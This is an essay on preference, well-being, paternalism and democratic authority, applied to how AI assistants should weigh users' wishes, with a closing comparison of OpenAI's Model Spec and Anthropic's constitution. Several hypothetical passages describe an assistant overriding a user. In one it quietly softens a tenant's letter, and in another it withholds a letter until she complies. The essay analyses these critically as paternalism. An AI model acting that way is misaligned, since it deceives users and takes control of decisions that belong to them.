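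Sobel argues that no single point of view may be able to take in all the lives a person could lead. Someone in a closed religious community may live contentedly partly because she knows little of other ways of life. A person who already knew the alternatives could not experience that life as she does. Reading a description would not convey what it is like, and if a person lived the lives one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. The theorist could suppose that the person forgets each life before starting another and remembers them all at the end, but it is unclear whether anyone could hold so many incompatible experiences together and rank them. Sobel also suggests that a vastly better informed self might see the actual person's life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

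Rosati questions whether the informed self has authority over the actual person. To appreciate some lives, a person would need more facts and also different traits, perhaps more patience, a different sense of humour or religious feeling. Someone with all the traits needed to appreciate every possible life might have little in common with the actual person, who could then reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should determine what is good for them. A defender can reply that the informed self needs only the facts relevant to the choice at hand. This reply works for Lonnie, but for the nun and the musician it doesn't settle how much the chooser would have to know, or how much she would have to change to know it.

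Nussbaum makes a different objection, that Harsanyi's conditions contain moral judgments he does not acknowledge. Vasanti, another of the women she interviewed, stayed for years with an abusive husband and thought of the abuse as something wives have to put up with. A frightened woman with no other means of support is hardly in the best state of mind for rational choice. But if the theory requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, it relies on a view about how people ought to live. Nussbaum finds the same problem in the philosopher Richard Brandt, who proposed testing desires by repeated, supposedly value-free reflection on the facts. Brandt discusses a rich man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save for his old age, and he thinks such reflection would weaken this "exaggerated" desire. Nussbaum objects that Brandt can't call the desire exaggerated without already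 having a view about how much people should care about money.

### Interests that do not depend on preferences

If correcting preferences requires a view of what is good for people, one could start with that view. On an objective account, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if the person doesn't want them and wouldn't want them if informed. This easily explains why the village women needed clean water before they asked for it. It also implies that everyone in a society could be wrong about what is good for them, which many people find either obviously true or alarming.

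Nussbaum's version is a list of central capabilities, things people should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from assault. She argues for the list on independent grounds, but also expects it to match much of what people would want if they were informed and unafraid, and counts that agreement in its favour. She thinks governments should secure these capabilities but leave people free not to use them, so that someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

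Gabriel discusses several possible targets for AI, and a person's interest is the one that fits an objective account. An assistant with this target could refuse to exploit a user's weak self-control, and could mention a deadline to a tenant who had not asked about it. But a list of goods would not tell the assistant how to weigh them for a particular user. Gabriel's list also includes autonomy, so an assistant that overrode a user's wishes to steer her towards the right answer would damage one of her interests to serve another.

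### By whose standard is it a mistake?

Behavioural economists, who study how real decisions depart from the textbook model of rational choice, often avoid committing themselves to an objective account of people's interests. The *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a series of Econlib blog posts about a book by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, describes "new paternalists" who use behavioural findings and claim to help people do better "not by some exogenous standard, but by their own standards". Rizzo and Whitman doubt that they do. In a passage reprinted in Part 5 of the series, they object that behavioural economists rejected the textbook model as a description of people but kept it as the standard for judging them.

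The textbook model of rationality requires complete and consistent preferences, much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Rizzo and Whitman see no reason why people's preferences must be either. Someone who has not yet decided how much they value quiet evenings may choose differently from week to week while they find out, and that inconsistency need not be a mistake. Rizzo and Whitman instead propose "inclusive rationality", which allows preferences to change, conflict or remain unsettled. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, they accept that people can be irrational even by this permissive standard, but say that examples that are both systematic and undeniable are extremely difficult to find.

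The cold-water experiment comes close to showing a mistake that does not depend on a particular theory of rationality. Kahneman and colleagues do appeal to a rule of rationality, that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse, and a person could reject that rule. But most of the students were also wrong about which trial had hurt more, which is a factual mistake under any theory of rationality. The mistaken forecasts do not depend on the textbook model either, because the researchers compared them with what people reported feeling. These forecasts show that people predicted their feelings wrongly, but not that anyone chose wrongly as a result.

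Rizzo and Whitman's objection is strongest against the findings on self-control. A man who plans in the morning to spend half an hour on Instagram, and spends two hours there in the evening, has two conflicting preferences. Calling the evening preference an error assumes that the morning plan expresses what he really wants, but the plan may be too strict and the evening choice more sensible. Allcott and colleagues have a partial answer, since their participants kept their limits for weeks, having felt on many evenings what they were giving up. For those participants, the restriction seems to have met their own standard. This is much less clear for people who overshoot a plan without ever trying to enforce it, and it is hard for an outsider to infer their true preferences.

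Adaptive preferences are different again, because they can be entirely consistent. Jayamma violated no rule of rational choice by accepting her wages. People who object that her acceptance reflects an injustice have to defend a view about fair pay.

### Whether someone else would err less

Even when people are clearly wrong about their own interests, somebody else might make the same error or a worse one. In their introduction to a journal issue on Rizzo and Whitman's book, Cowen and Dold (2021) note that the book ends by examining how regulators behave. If biases are as common as behavioural economists think, the officials who try to correct them presumably have them too. The *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* asks how Rizzo and Whitman can use findings of bias against officials after casting so much doubt on those findings. But Rizzo and Whitman can reply that officials have less to correct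 if the findings are unsound, and that the findings apply to officials too if they are sound.

Kahneman and colleagues report two studies in which outsiders with no stake in the result made the same mistake as the people who had suffered the pain. In the colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse who were present rated each patient's overall discomfort. Like the patients, they went by the worst and final moments and ignored the length of the procedure. In an earlier experiment, people read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by a stranger every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the only difference was five more minutes of discomfort.

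An outsider with better evidence can judge a person's interests better than the person does. A friend who told a worried assistant professor how earlier candidates had felt after missing tenure would probably have given her a more accurate forecast than her own, even without any special knowledge of her. Health workers could know that a village's water was unsafe when the villagers did not. In these cases the helper can share the information and leave the decision to the person, much as Mill recommended. To justify overruling the person, the helper would have to show that people still choose badly once they have the information, and that the helper would choose better.

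The helper also has to want to help. A social media company can record how long each user spends on its app more accurately than most users could recall, but it may also profit when they stay longer than they intended. Allcott and colleagues report that Meta and Google were found liable in K.G.M. v. Meta in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

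## The case for deferring to people even when they are wrong

Many philosophers think a person's own decision should stand even when a helper knows better and only wants to help. They have developed the argument most fully in politics, against epistocracy, a system that gives people political power according to how much they know. Voting differs from asking an assistant for a letter because a vote affects everyone, but both cases raise the question of whether knowing best is a reason to be in charge.

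### Rule by those who know

Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. He argued that most people lack the talent to think well about hard political questions, that politicians win office by appealing to them, and that philosophers with the wisdom and character to govern should rule instead. John Stuart Mill defended each adult's right to run their own life, but he did not think everyone should have an equal say in governing others. He proposed giving every rational adult at least one vote and the better educated more than one, as Christiano and Bajaj recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*.

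A common reply to Plato is that voters' errors cancel out, since some people guess too high and others too low. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that most voters err in the same direction on economic questions. His evidence is a 1996 survey in which 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions. Respondents rated possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, on a scale from 0 ("not a reason at all") to 2 ("major reason"). Caplan reports the average ratings in *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002).

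| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Caplan tested whether economists disagree with the public because they are rich and secure. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race shrank the gap only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology made it a little wider. The survey shows that the two groups disagree, but it shows that the public is wrong only if the economists are right, which Caplan thinks is the sensible presumption. Some beliefs can be checked directly against the facts. In another survey, 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest items in the federal budget, while only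 14 per cent named Social Security, which is far larger.

Caplan's explanation is that political mistakes do almost no harm to the person who makes them. Underestimating the dangers of drinking can ruin someone's life, but being wrong about immigration barely affects it, because one vote almost never changes the result. People are therefore free to believe whatever feels good. He would leave more decisions to markets and private choice, and he suggests giving graduates an extra vote or letting a council of economists strike down laws.

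Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts from justice instead. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the man for being a Muslim. Nobody would think the defendant had a duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if he were guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to lose their liberty or property through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. He applies this to elections, since voters choose who will wield the state's power over everyone. He would require voters to pass an exam, something like a driving test, on basic social science and facts about the candidates.

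### Whether anyone can be trusted to decide for others

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the rulers in such a system, whom he called guardians, would need to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and want to do so rather than serve themselves. He doubted that anybody could show they met all three conditions. Experts know a great deal about narrow subjects, but political choices also require judgments about which risks are worth running. A physicist can calculate what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, but this gives her no special authority on when a government may threaten to use one.

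Dahl therefore argued that adults should count as the best judges of their own interests unless a would-be guardian makes a compelling case that they are not. He drew partly on Mill's argument that people know their own situation best, and partly on history, in which groups without a vote have usually found their interests neglected. Christiano and Bajaj cite the example of Black Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965.

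Like Mill's argument, Dahl's is comparative, so one bad decision by an ordinary person does not refute it. A guardian who would have done better in one case may do worse over the years, especially once nobody can remove him. But the argument depends on guardians being hard to identify and trust, and it would be much weaker if somebody could prove both their knowledge and their goodwill.

According to *Authority and Expertise*, when people hand a decision to an expert because their own judgment is unreliable, the expert's authority depends on correcting that weakness. That authority fails if following the expert exposes them to much the same problem. For example, a tenant who can't tell good legal advice from bad may be equally unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

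### What makes the expert the boss

Even if the expert is easy to identify, we still have to ask whether expertise gives them the right to decide for others. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which these are, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

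Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another test of when political power is legitimate. He holds that nobody may have power over others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Racists and people who simply want to dominate others do not qualify, but many people with false beliefs do. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, that would not entitle a state to force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because the atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

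Reasonable people could likewise doubt any list of wise voters. Those who passed Brennan's exam might come disproportionately from one class or race and share biases the exam did not detect, and those biases could do more harm than their knowledge did good. Estlund thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect this, even without proof that it would happen.

Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He accepts Estlund's test and concedes that his exam would fail it, because a competent voter could fail the exam. For example, someone might know nothing about the candidates but sensibly vote the way her well-informed sister recommends. Brennan concludes that restricting the vote is unjust, but less unjust than letting everyone vote. This is a smaller concession than it appears, because he only needs his system to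 be better than the existing one. But whoever wrote the exam and chose the pass mark would hold considerable power over everyone who failed.

Other philosophers doubt that Estlund has ruled out epistocracy altogether. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that he overlooks some plausible forms of it, but agrees that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority. Landa and Pevnick (2019) reject the usual choice between democracy and epistocracy. They think a well-functioning representative democracy is already a kind of epistocracy, and that it avoids the objections about biased experts and reasonable disagreement.

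Estlund argues that a mistaken decision can be binding, but only if the people or procedure behind it are right often enough. Fairness alone is not sufficient. Flipping a coin is fair because it gives everyone equal influence, yet hardly anybody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong, but he would have little reason to respect the verdict if juries decided at random. Similarly, a citizen may have to pay a tax that really is unjust, because the procedure that produced it tends to do better than chance.

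### Equal standing and an equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the Christiano of the robot experiments) defends equal votes on grounds that depend less on how well people vote. He starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. But people disagree about what those interests are, and each person tends to understand their own life better than other people's and to favour their own interests. A ruler who sincerely tried to treat everyone equally would rely on his own biased judgment, and the people he ruled could not tell whether he had succeeded.

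Thomas Christiano thinks people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others are treating them as equals. In his view, when people disagree about how to organise the society they share, only an equal say for each person lets everyone see that they are being treated this way. Giving graduates two votes might produce better laws, but it would publicly treat everyone else's view of the common good as worth half as much.

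By the same reasoning, a majority may not take away some people's votes or basic liberties, because that would destroy the equality that gave its decisions authority. A minority that loses every vote is a harder problem, because its members have an equal say but may reasonably doubt that their interests count equally.

The argument works best for decisions that people have to make together. A tenant's letter to her landlord doesn't require a vote, and her equal standing is a reason to let her decide how to write it.

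### When many people judge better than one

Another defence of democracy is that people who are often wrong individually may be right as a group. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how this could happen. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independent of whether the others are right.

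Take three voters, each right 55 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 0.166. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. Adding these gives 0.575, so the majority is already slightly more reliable than any one voter. For 101 voters, the calculation adds up the probabilities of getting 51 right, 52 right and so on:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k), for k = 51 to 101

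Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The total is about 0.84, and with 1,001 voters it passes 0.999.

But if each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Caplan in effect claims that the public is in this position on economic policy. The theorem cannot show whether he is right, because the voters' competence is one of its assumptions.

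Independence is even harder to secure. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool most of them at once. Citizens may share a language, assumptions and a few news sources.

Suppose we change the example so that the shared evidence is good on three questions out of four, where each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and misleading on the fourth, where each is right only 40 per cent of the time. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is now right about 74 per cent of the time instead of 84. Larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones, but adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 75 per cent, because a large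 group almost always gets the misleading questions wrong.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that democracy should be expected to beat rule by experts because it draws on people who think differently. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers take turns improving on a solution. The ablest individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, so a random group with more varied methods can do better than a group of the best. Critics dispute both the theorem and her use of it. One complaint is that the result follows largely from the theorem's assumptions, which guarantee that whenever the group is stuck, somebody in the population can find an improvement. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, which voters often do not.

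Both arguments suggest that a group is wrong less often than its critics suppose, but neither gives a reason to follow the group when it is wrong. Condorcet's theorem may even support too strong a conclusion, because if its conditions held in a large election, the losing side ought to infer that it had been mistaken. The theorem also requires a correct answer, so it applies to a question such as which of two limericks is funnier only if one of them is in fact funnier.

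### The insult in paternalism

Caplan and Brennan object to incompetent voting because other people have to live with the results. Caplan normally thinks people should be free to make mistakes that affect only themselves. Brennan thinks everyone has a basic right to decide for themselves but not for others. Neither gives a reason to overrule a tenant about her own letter. Their arguments apply more readily to raters, whose choices help shape an assistant that other people will use.

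Overriding a person's choice for their own good is called paternalism. One objection is that it usually makes people worse off, but the philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) thinks it can be wrong even when it helps. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when they take over a matter that is rightly someone else's to control, because they consider their own judgment or ability superior. She considers this disrespectful whether or not it restricts anyone's freedom. A developer would be treating tenants this way if they made an assistant quietly soften tenants' letters because they thought tenants were too hot-headed to know what works, even if softer letters recovered more deposits.

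Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines paternalism more narrowly, as trying to improve someone's life because one doubts their ability to manage the decision well even with the relevant information. Quong thinks this denies people their standing as free and equal adults, able to form and carry out their own plans. Telling the tenant about a legal deadline is not paternalistic on his definition, because it gives her a fact and leaves her to use it. Withholding the letter until she agrees to mention the deadline would be paternalistic.

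A low opinion of someone's judgment is sometimes correct. Someone who hides a friend's cigarettes after the friend has promised to quit expects her to give in, and may well be right. Quong can allow that a great enough benefit outweighs the wrong, but he then has to weigh an insult against a lost deposit or a shortened life, and neither he nor Shiffrin explains exactly how to do that.

A more modest principle avoids that problem. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, distinguishes two objections to interfering with people for their own good. The strong objection is that this motive can itself make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The weak one is that the motive, however good, is often not enough to justify interference that would be wrong without it. The tenant needs only the weak objection. She can argue that being right about landlords does not give someone else control of her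 letter, without having to show that anyone insulted her.

### Steering people without forbidding anything

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think much of this conflict is avoidable. A school cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and children take more of whatever they see first. Thaler and Sunstein think the manager should choose the order that leaves the children better off, rather than a random order or the most profitable one. They call this a nudge, a measure that changes behaviour predictably while leaving every option open and without significantly changing what anything costs. Nudges aimed at adults should leave them better off "as judged by themselves".

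Nudges can have large effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent among employees with similar service who had been required to sign up themselves. Anyone was still free to leave the plan. Thaler and Sunstein can also point out that some default is unavoidable. This applies to AI assistants too, since a developer has to decide whether a draft letter will be firm or gentle when the user hasn't said.

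That reply answers the complaint about freedom better than the complaint about respect. Setting a default because people are too lazy or short-sighted to choose well still reflects a low opinion of them. And if a nudge works because people don't notice it, they have no chance to object.

The economist Robert Sugden raises a different objection in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). To nudge people towards what they themselves would judge better, a planner has to know what they would choose if they made no mistakes. Sugden thinks this assumes a perfectly rational person inside each real one, with settled preferences that psychology distorts. If a customer takes whichever comes first, cake or fruit, she may have no deeper preference for the planner to discover.

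Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. He thinks each person has reason to want the chance to get whatever they turn out to want, provided they pay for it and others are willing to supply it. On his view, people need not be consistent from one day to the next or justify their choices to anyone, and they haven't asked a planner to work out which choices are best for them.

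This explains why somebody could resent help that made them healthier, but it explains less well why people sometimes want fewer opportunities. Sugden doubts that people want to bind themselves as often as behavioural economists suppose, yet most of the social media users Allcott and colleagues studied set limits on their own use. Sugden can count the limit-setting tool as one more opportunity, which the users chose freely, but it was useful to them because it took away an option they expected to want later.

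### What deference requires and where it stops

You can defer to someone and still openly disagree with them. A friend can tell the tenant that her letter is a mistake, explain why, and even refuse to help with it, as long as he does not pretend to help while writing something else.

Her authority covers her own affairs, so it does not extend to threatening the landlord or claiming for invented damage. Philosophers disagree about exactly where other people's affairs begin. The usual test is whether an act harms others, but Estlund points out that most people think the law may forbid even harmless trespass, such as a stranger napping in an empty house. An alternative test is whether the act interferes with other people's freedom to use what is theirs.

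Authority also requires some competence. Parents may overrule a small child, and Estlund thinks this shows that people can lose even a right that doesn't rest on good judgment if their judgment is bad enough. He allows interference only when the person's competence is below some threshold and whoever interferes is competent enough to prevent serious errors. Having better judgment than a competent adult is not enough. An AI system might come to give better legal advice than almost any tenant could work out alone, but if the threshold is fixed, the tenant keeps her authority however good the system becomes. If authority depended only on the gap in competence, adults would lose authority over their own lives as the systems advising them improved.

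A decision can also fail to count because of how it came about. Agreement obtained by threats or lies authorises nothing. Agreement given in honest ignorance is less clear-cut. Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once the man knows about the danger, Mill thinks the decision is normally his. By this standard, a tenant who approved a letter without knowing of a deadline has not yet decided to ignore the deadline.

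The principle gives least guidance when one person wants two incompatible things. Suppose a man asks an assistant in the morning to keep him off Instagram, and in the evening asks to be let back on. The assistant can't defer to both requests. Sometimes the person has decided in advance which instruction should take priority. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begs for release. Following the earlier order respects a decision he made about this conflict. Without such an order, the assistant has to choose between the man's two wishes, and it is hard to see how it could do that without relying on its own view of what is good for him.

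### How AI researchers use the argument

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, applies the argument to an assistant that helps academics review conference papers. One reviewer tends to be harsh. What the slides call liberal assistance would help him write harsh reviews more consistently, while illiberal assistance would push him towards the constructive tone that the conference prefers. The recommended default is to respect people's preferences and to override them in three situations:

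- they seriously harm others;
- they formed under bad conditions, such as tiredness or manipulation;
- they would do collective damage if everyone acted on them.

The system should explain any override and let the person appeal.

Harsh reviews hurt the authors who receive them, so overriding the reviewer need not be paternalistic. The tiredness condition is much broader than Estlund's requirement of incompetence, because many competent adults write reviews late at night. A developer who discounted everything they wanted when tired would constantly overrule them. The slides also include the caveat that "community standards" may be the habits of the dominant group.

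Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, who work on how people can supervise AI, responded to a critic who suggested that an AI system good enough at predicting people could predict what a human committee would say about a proposal and treat the prediction as the committee's feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet. They replied that they were hesitant to adopt "AI paternalism", in which people assume the AI knows best and ignore human disagreement, though they allowed that it might sometimes be appropriate for safety. They cared more about human involvement in training, testing and monitoring than about having a person approve each decision.

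Their reasons are closer to Dahl's than to Shiffrin's. They ask how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate without consulting people, and they note that values change and that a capable system might behave differently in use than it did in testing. These are reasons to doubt that a guardian is trustworthy, and better methods of checking would weaken them. The argument from authority would hold even if the predictions were perfect, just as a surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient will agree to an operation still has to ask.

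## The case for following agreed standards instead of preferences

A tenant has authority over her own affairs, but an assistant still has to decide how to advise her and what to do when her wishes conflict. Human advisers often rely on the standards of their profession for this. A good lawyer, for example, mentions a deadline even if the client would rather not hear about it. Some researchers think AI systems should similarly follow standards, and treat people's preferences as information about how to meet them.

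Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this case at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They present it as a critical review and research agenda, and do not claim to have a decisive argument for any single point.

### Four assumptions about preferences

Tan and colleagues call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

- people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences;
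- rationality means maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard;
- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible;
- an AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these.

The first thesis allows for mistakes. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Tan and colleagues object that the model treats mistakes as random noise, when people also make systematic ones. If most raters mistake length for thoroughness, more comparisons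 will only reinforce the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Tan and colleagues would prefer models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

They also doubt that one number can represent every preference. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better and still not think they are equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better choice, and for many people it would not.

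Defenders of the second thesis reply that leaving options unranked is irrational because it exposes a person to losses. Suppose a woman has no preference between staying and emigrating, or between emigrating and staying with slightly less money. She trades staying for emigrating, then emigrating for staying with less money. Both trades were acceptable to her, but she ends up with a worse version of what she started with. Drawing on Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, Tan and colleagues answer that she needs only a rule against accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She can then refuse the second trade without ranking staying against emigrating. They add that expected utility theory does not determine which basic preferences are worth having, since it applies equally to a tenant who wants her deposit back and one who wants to ruin her landlord.

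Tan and colleagues accept the third thesis for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade quality against cost. They reject it for an assistant that helps someone over many years. If her preferences change because she has learned something, the assistant can follow the better-informed ones. But a person can also take up a new way of life, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Adding up rewards over many conversations creates a further problem:

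U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Here s is the situation at each step and c is the context, such as the user's current request. A system can raise this total by answering better, but also by steering the user towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it, which Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose every person and the AI system meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

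U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but comparing a tenant's gain with a landlord's loss still requires a moral judgment that utility theory does not supply. Tan and colleagues also think that nobody could compute the best outcome for all of humanity, and that no developer able to build such an impartial system would have an incentive to do so. An attempt would concentrate immense power in whoever tried.

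### Why preferences might not be basic

The most important objection to relying on preference judgments is that people build their preferences from reasons and values. Tan and colleagues call preference a thin idea, because it shows only that one option seemed better. They contrast it with richer ideas such as helpfulness, honesty or health, which people use to describe a thing as well as to praise it.

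One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by several separate standards, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then acts. For example, a tenant choosing between two letters to her landlord might rate letter A higher for warmth and letter B higher for legal accuracy. She may pick A if the landlord is her uncle, because warmth then counts for more, but the same values could lead her to B if the landlord is a company. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference only when asked for one.

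Raters' reasons matter when a model has to handle a request nobody has rated. Suppose two raters choose letter A, one because it is warm and the other because he wrongly thinks the deadline in letter B is invented. If they then compare a warm letter that has a false deadline with a curt one that has the right deadline, the first rater may choose the warm letter again, while the second would choose the accurate one once he had checked the law. A developer who knew their reasons could have predicted this.

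Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences can be proxies for people's values but should not be the target of training. This goes further than the argument about how preferences form can support. A tenant who weighs money against family peace is running their own life, so their considered decision may deserve more deference than any of the reasons behind it. The argument is much stronger against a rater's quick click, because someone else did the weighing and the click does not record it.

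### What a good assistant would do

Tan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume that it knew what its user wanted, or that her preferences in one setting applied in another. When a choice was hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best. It would respect the values behind her requests, sometimes putting them ahead of the requests themselves, and might refuse to help her harm someone else.

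Judging answers by agreed standards can produce a different verdict from asking people what they like. Suppose a tenant whose landlord is her uncle asks whether to take him to court. Answer 1 tells her to sue and promises that she will be glad she did. Answer 2 explains her chances, the cost and the deadline, and adds that only she can judge how much the money matters compared with her relationship with her uncle.

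Suppose also that three in four tenants as angry as she is prefer answer 1, but three in four of the same tenants say a good assistant would give answer 2, because no assistant could know that she would be glad. Training on the tenants' preferences would encourage confident advice about suing relatives, while training on their judgments of what a good assistant would say would discourage it.

The second question asks for more than a preference about assistants, because a rater can be wrong about it in a way that she can't be wrong about what she likes. If she chose answer 1 as the work of a good assistant and then learned that it misstated the law, she would have reason to withdraw her verdict.

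Tan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly this way. The InstructGPT raters, for example, judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than simply reporting what they would enjoy reading. On this view, developers can keep the method, but they have described it wrongly and should put more care into the standard they give raters.

### Standards that are fair to different people

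People who are never asked to rate a model's output can still have a stake in it. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having it. Counting their answers is a reasonable way to learn what would please users now, but a poor way to decide whether the model should copy the stories, because users' enjoyment does not cancel the writers' claim. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

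Tan and colleagues would have the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate its standards. Different systems could then follow different rules, and people with conflicting aims could agree on limits without agreeing on what makes a life good. The researchers also see a practical advantage, since self-interested companies and users can accept rules that benefit all of them, while maximising everyone's combined preferences would require someone unusually benevolent in charge.

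*A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Iason Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling, both of Google, also bases its argument on fairness. They criticise the common proposal that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because it gives too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. For example, helping the tenant recover her deposit takes money from the landlord, and the word "helpful" does not settle how hard the assistant should push.

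More fundamentally, Gabriel and Keeling think developers owe a justification to the people affected by AI systems, who hold different beliefs about value but all have to live with what the systems do. They think neither helpfulness nor obedience to the user's intentions provides that justification, and they would align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the right principles as the outcome of fair deliberation across society, and includes laws, norms and ethical standards among them. On this account, an assistant can go wrong by serving its user too well. For example, a letter that frightened the landlord into paying money he did not owe might please the tenant and still be unfair to the landlord.

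### The standards that OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists principles and instructions for its models, and the company's *Model Release Notes* record revisions up to August 2026. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar purpose but contains more explanation and fewer rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI compares its models to "a high-integrity human assistant", which is close to the ideal that Tan and colleagues describe.

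| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | Maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives |
| Longer-term well-being | Aim at benefit to the user, and not at revenue or time spent in the app without benefit; do not foster isolation or emotional reliance | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing; avoid encouraging reliance that the person would not endorse on reflection |
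| Paternalism | Make as many instructions as possible easy to override | Avoid moralising, and condescension about people's ability to decide for themselves |
| Conflicts | Follow the instruction with the higher rank | Weigh the considerations, leaning towards autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only the person who chose it |

OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's other system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can displace them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast him. His request outranks the default against abuse, so the model should generally comply. A request for help making a bomb conflicts with a higher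 rule. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

The ranking favours the user's choice on most matters of taste and opinion, but not on every question of well-being. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI put the section at the root level, so an adult who wants an AI companion to replace his friends can't switch it off. Shiffrin might well call this paternalistic. Quong would ask whether OpenAI had acted because it doubted such users' ability to manage their own lives. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. These are easier to defend because even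 Mill limited his argument to adults.

Anthropic leaves more of these conflicts to the model's judgment. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution has Claude provide it while helping the person find other support. Reliance counts as healthy if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can reasonably keep asking. The standard therefore still depends on informed preferences, which are difficult to identify.

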